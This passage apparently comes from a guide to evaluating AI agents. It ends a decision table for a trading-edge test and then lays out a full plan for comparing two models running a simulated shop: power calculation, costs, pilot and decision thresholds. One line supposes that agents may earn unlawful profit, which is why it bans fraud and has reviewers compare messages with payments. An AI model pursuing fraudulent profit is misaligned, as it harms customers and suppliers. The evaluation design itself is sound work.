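| 1.7 to 2.8 cents | The result is undecided |
| Below 1.7 cents | An edge of 4 cents or more is unlikely |
| Below −0.3 cents | In addition, bets of this kind and size are unlikely to cover the agent's model fees |

The first conclusion also requires the agent to beat 97.5% of the null runs, in case all contracts of that kind were cheap. If an agent stops early with a profit, the evaluator may claim an edge, but the measured edge is probably too large. An agent that hits the $3,000 limit stays in the results as a failure. None of these outcomes would support a claim about shares, much larger bets or the next version of the model.

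### A plan for a simulated business

A company wants to know which of two models would run a small online shop better. This is a ranking claim, so both models can face the same customers and suppliers.

| Item | Decision |
|---|---|
| Claim | Model A earns more than model B in a simulated year, after model fees |
| Registered entrants | A and B, with common settings and the same explicit ban on fraud |
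| Comparison | A's profit minus B's in the same simulated world, plus a shop with fixed rules in every world |
| Smallest difference worth detecting | $1,500 a year, the assumed cost of switching models |
| Length and runs | One simulated year per run, two runs per model in each of 24 new worlds |
| Risk limits | $10,000 of starting money and at most $2,000 of credit |
| Analysis | One average difference per world, then a t-test on the 24 differences |
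| Stopping rule | Complete all 96 runs before comparing the models |

Each world has different suppliers, customers and demand, and the developers have not seen any of the worlds. Crashed runs resume from the last saved day. Bankrupt runs keep their final balance, including debts. Reviewers compare messages with payments and report lawful and unlawful profit separately.

The number of worlds depends on two assumed figures. One model's runs in the same world vary with a standard deviation of $2,000, and A's true lead over B varies between worlds with a standard deviation of $1,500. With k runs per model in each world, the number of worlds needed is

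7.85 × (1,500² + 2 × 2,000²/k) ÷ 1,500²

The test needs 36 worlds with one run per model in each world, or 22 with two. The evaluator has to estimate the variance, so each design needs two more worlds, for totals of 38 and 24. At an assumed $150 in model fees per run, the first design costs $11,400 and the second $14,400. The extra $3,000 lets the evaluator separate differences between worlds from the models' own randomness.

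Before the test, the evaluator should run a pilot to check the assumed figures and adjust the number of worlds, without looking at which model is ahead. A pilot with 16 runs in four practice worlds costs $2,400. If runs of one model vary by $4,000 instead of $2,000, the test needs 66 worlds and costs $39,600. Building the worlds takes an assumed 80 hours, and reviewing all 112 runs takes 28. With labor at $50 an hour, the whole project, including the pilot, costs about $22,200 under the original assumptions.

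With 24 worlds, the standard error of A's average lead is about $510, and the 95% interval extends about $1,060 on either side.

| A's average lead | What the evaluator may say |
|---|---|
| Above $2,560 | A earns more, by enough to repay the cost of switching within a year |
| $1,060 to $2,560 | A earns more, but the lead may not repay that cost within a year |
| $440 to $1,060 | The result is undecided |
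| −$440 to $440 | Neither model leads by as much as $1,500 |

The same limits apply in reverse if B is ahead. All these statements are about shops from this simulator, so the company would still need a trial in its own shop. If the fixed rules earn more than both models, the company may not want either model to run the shop alone.
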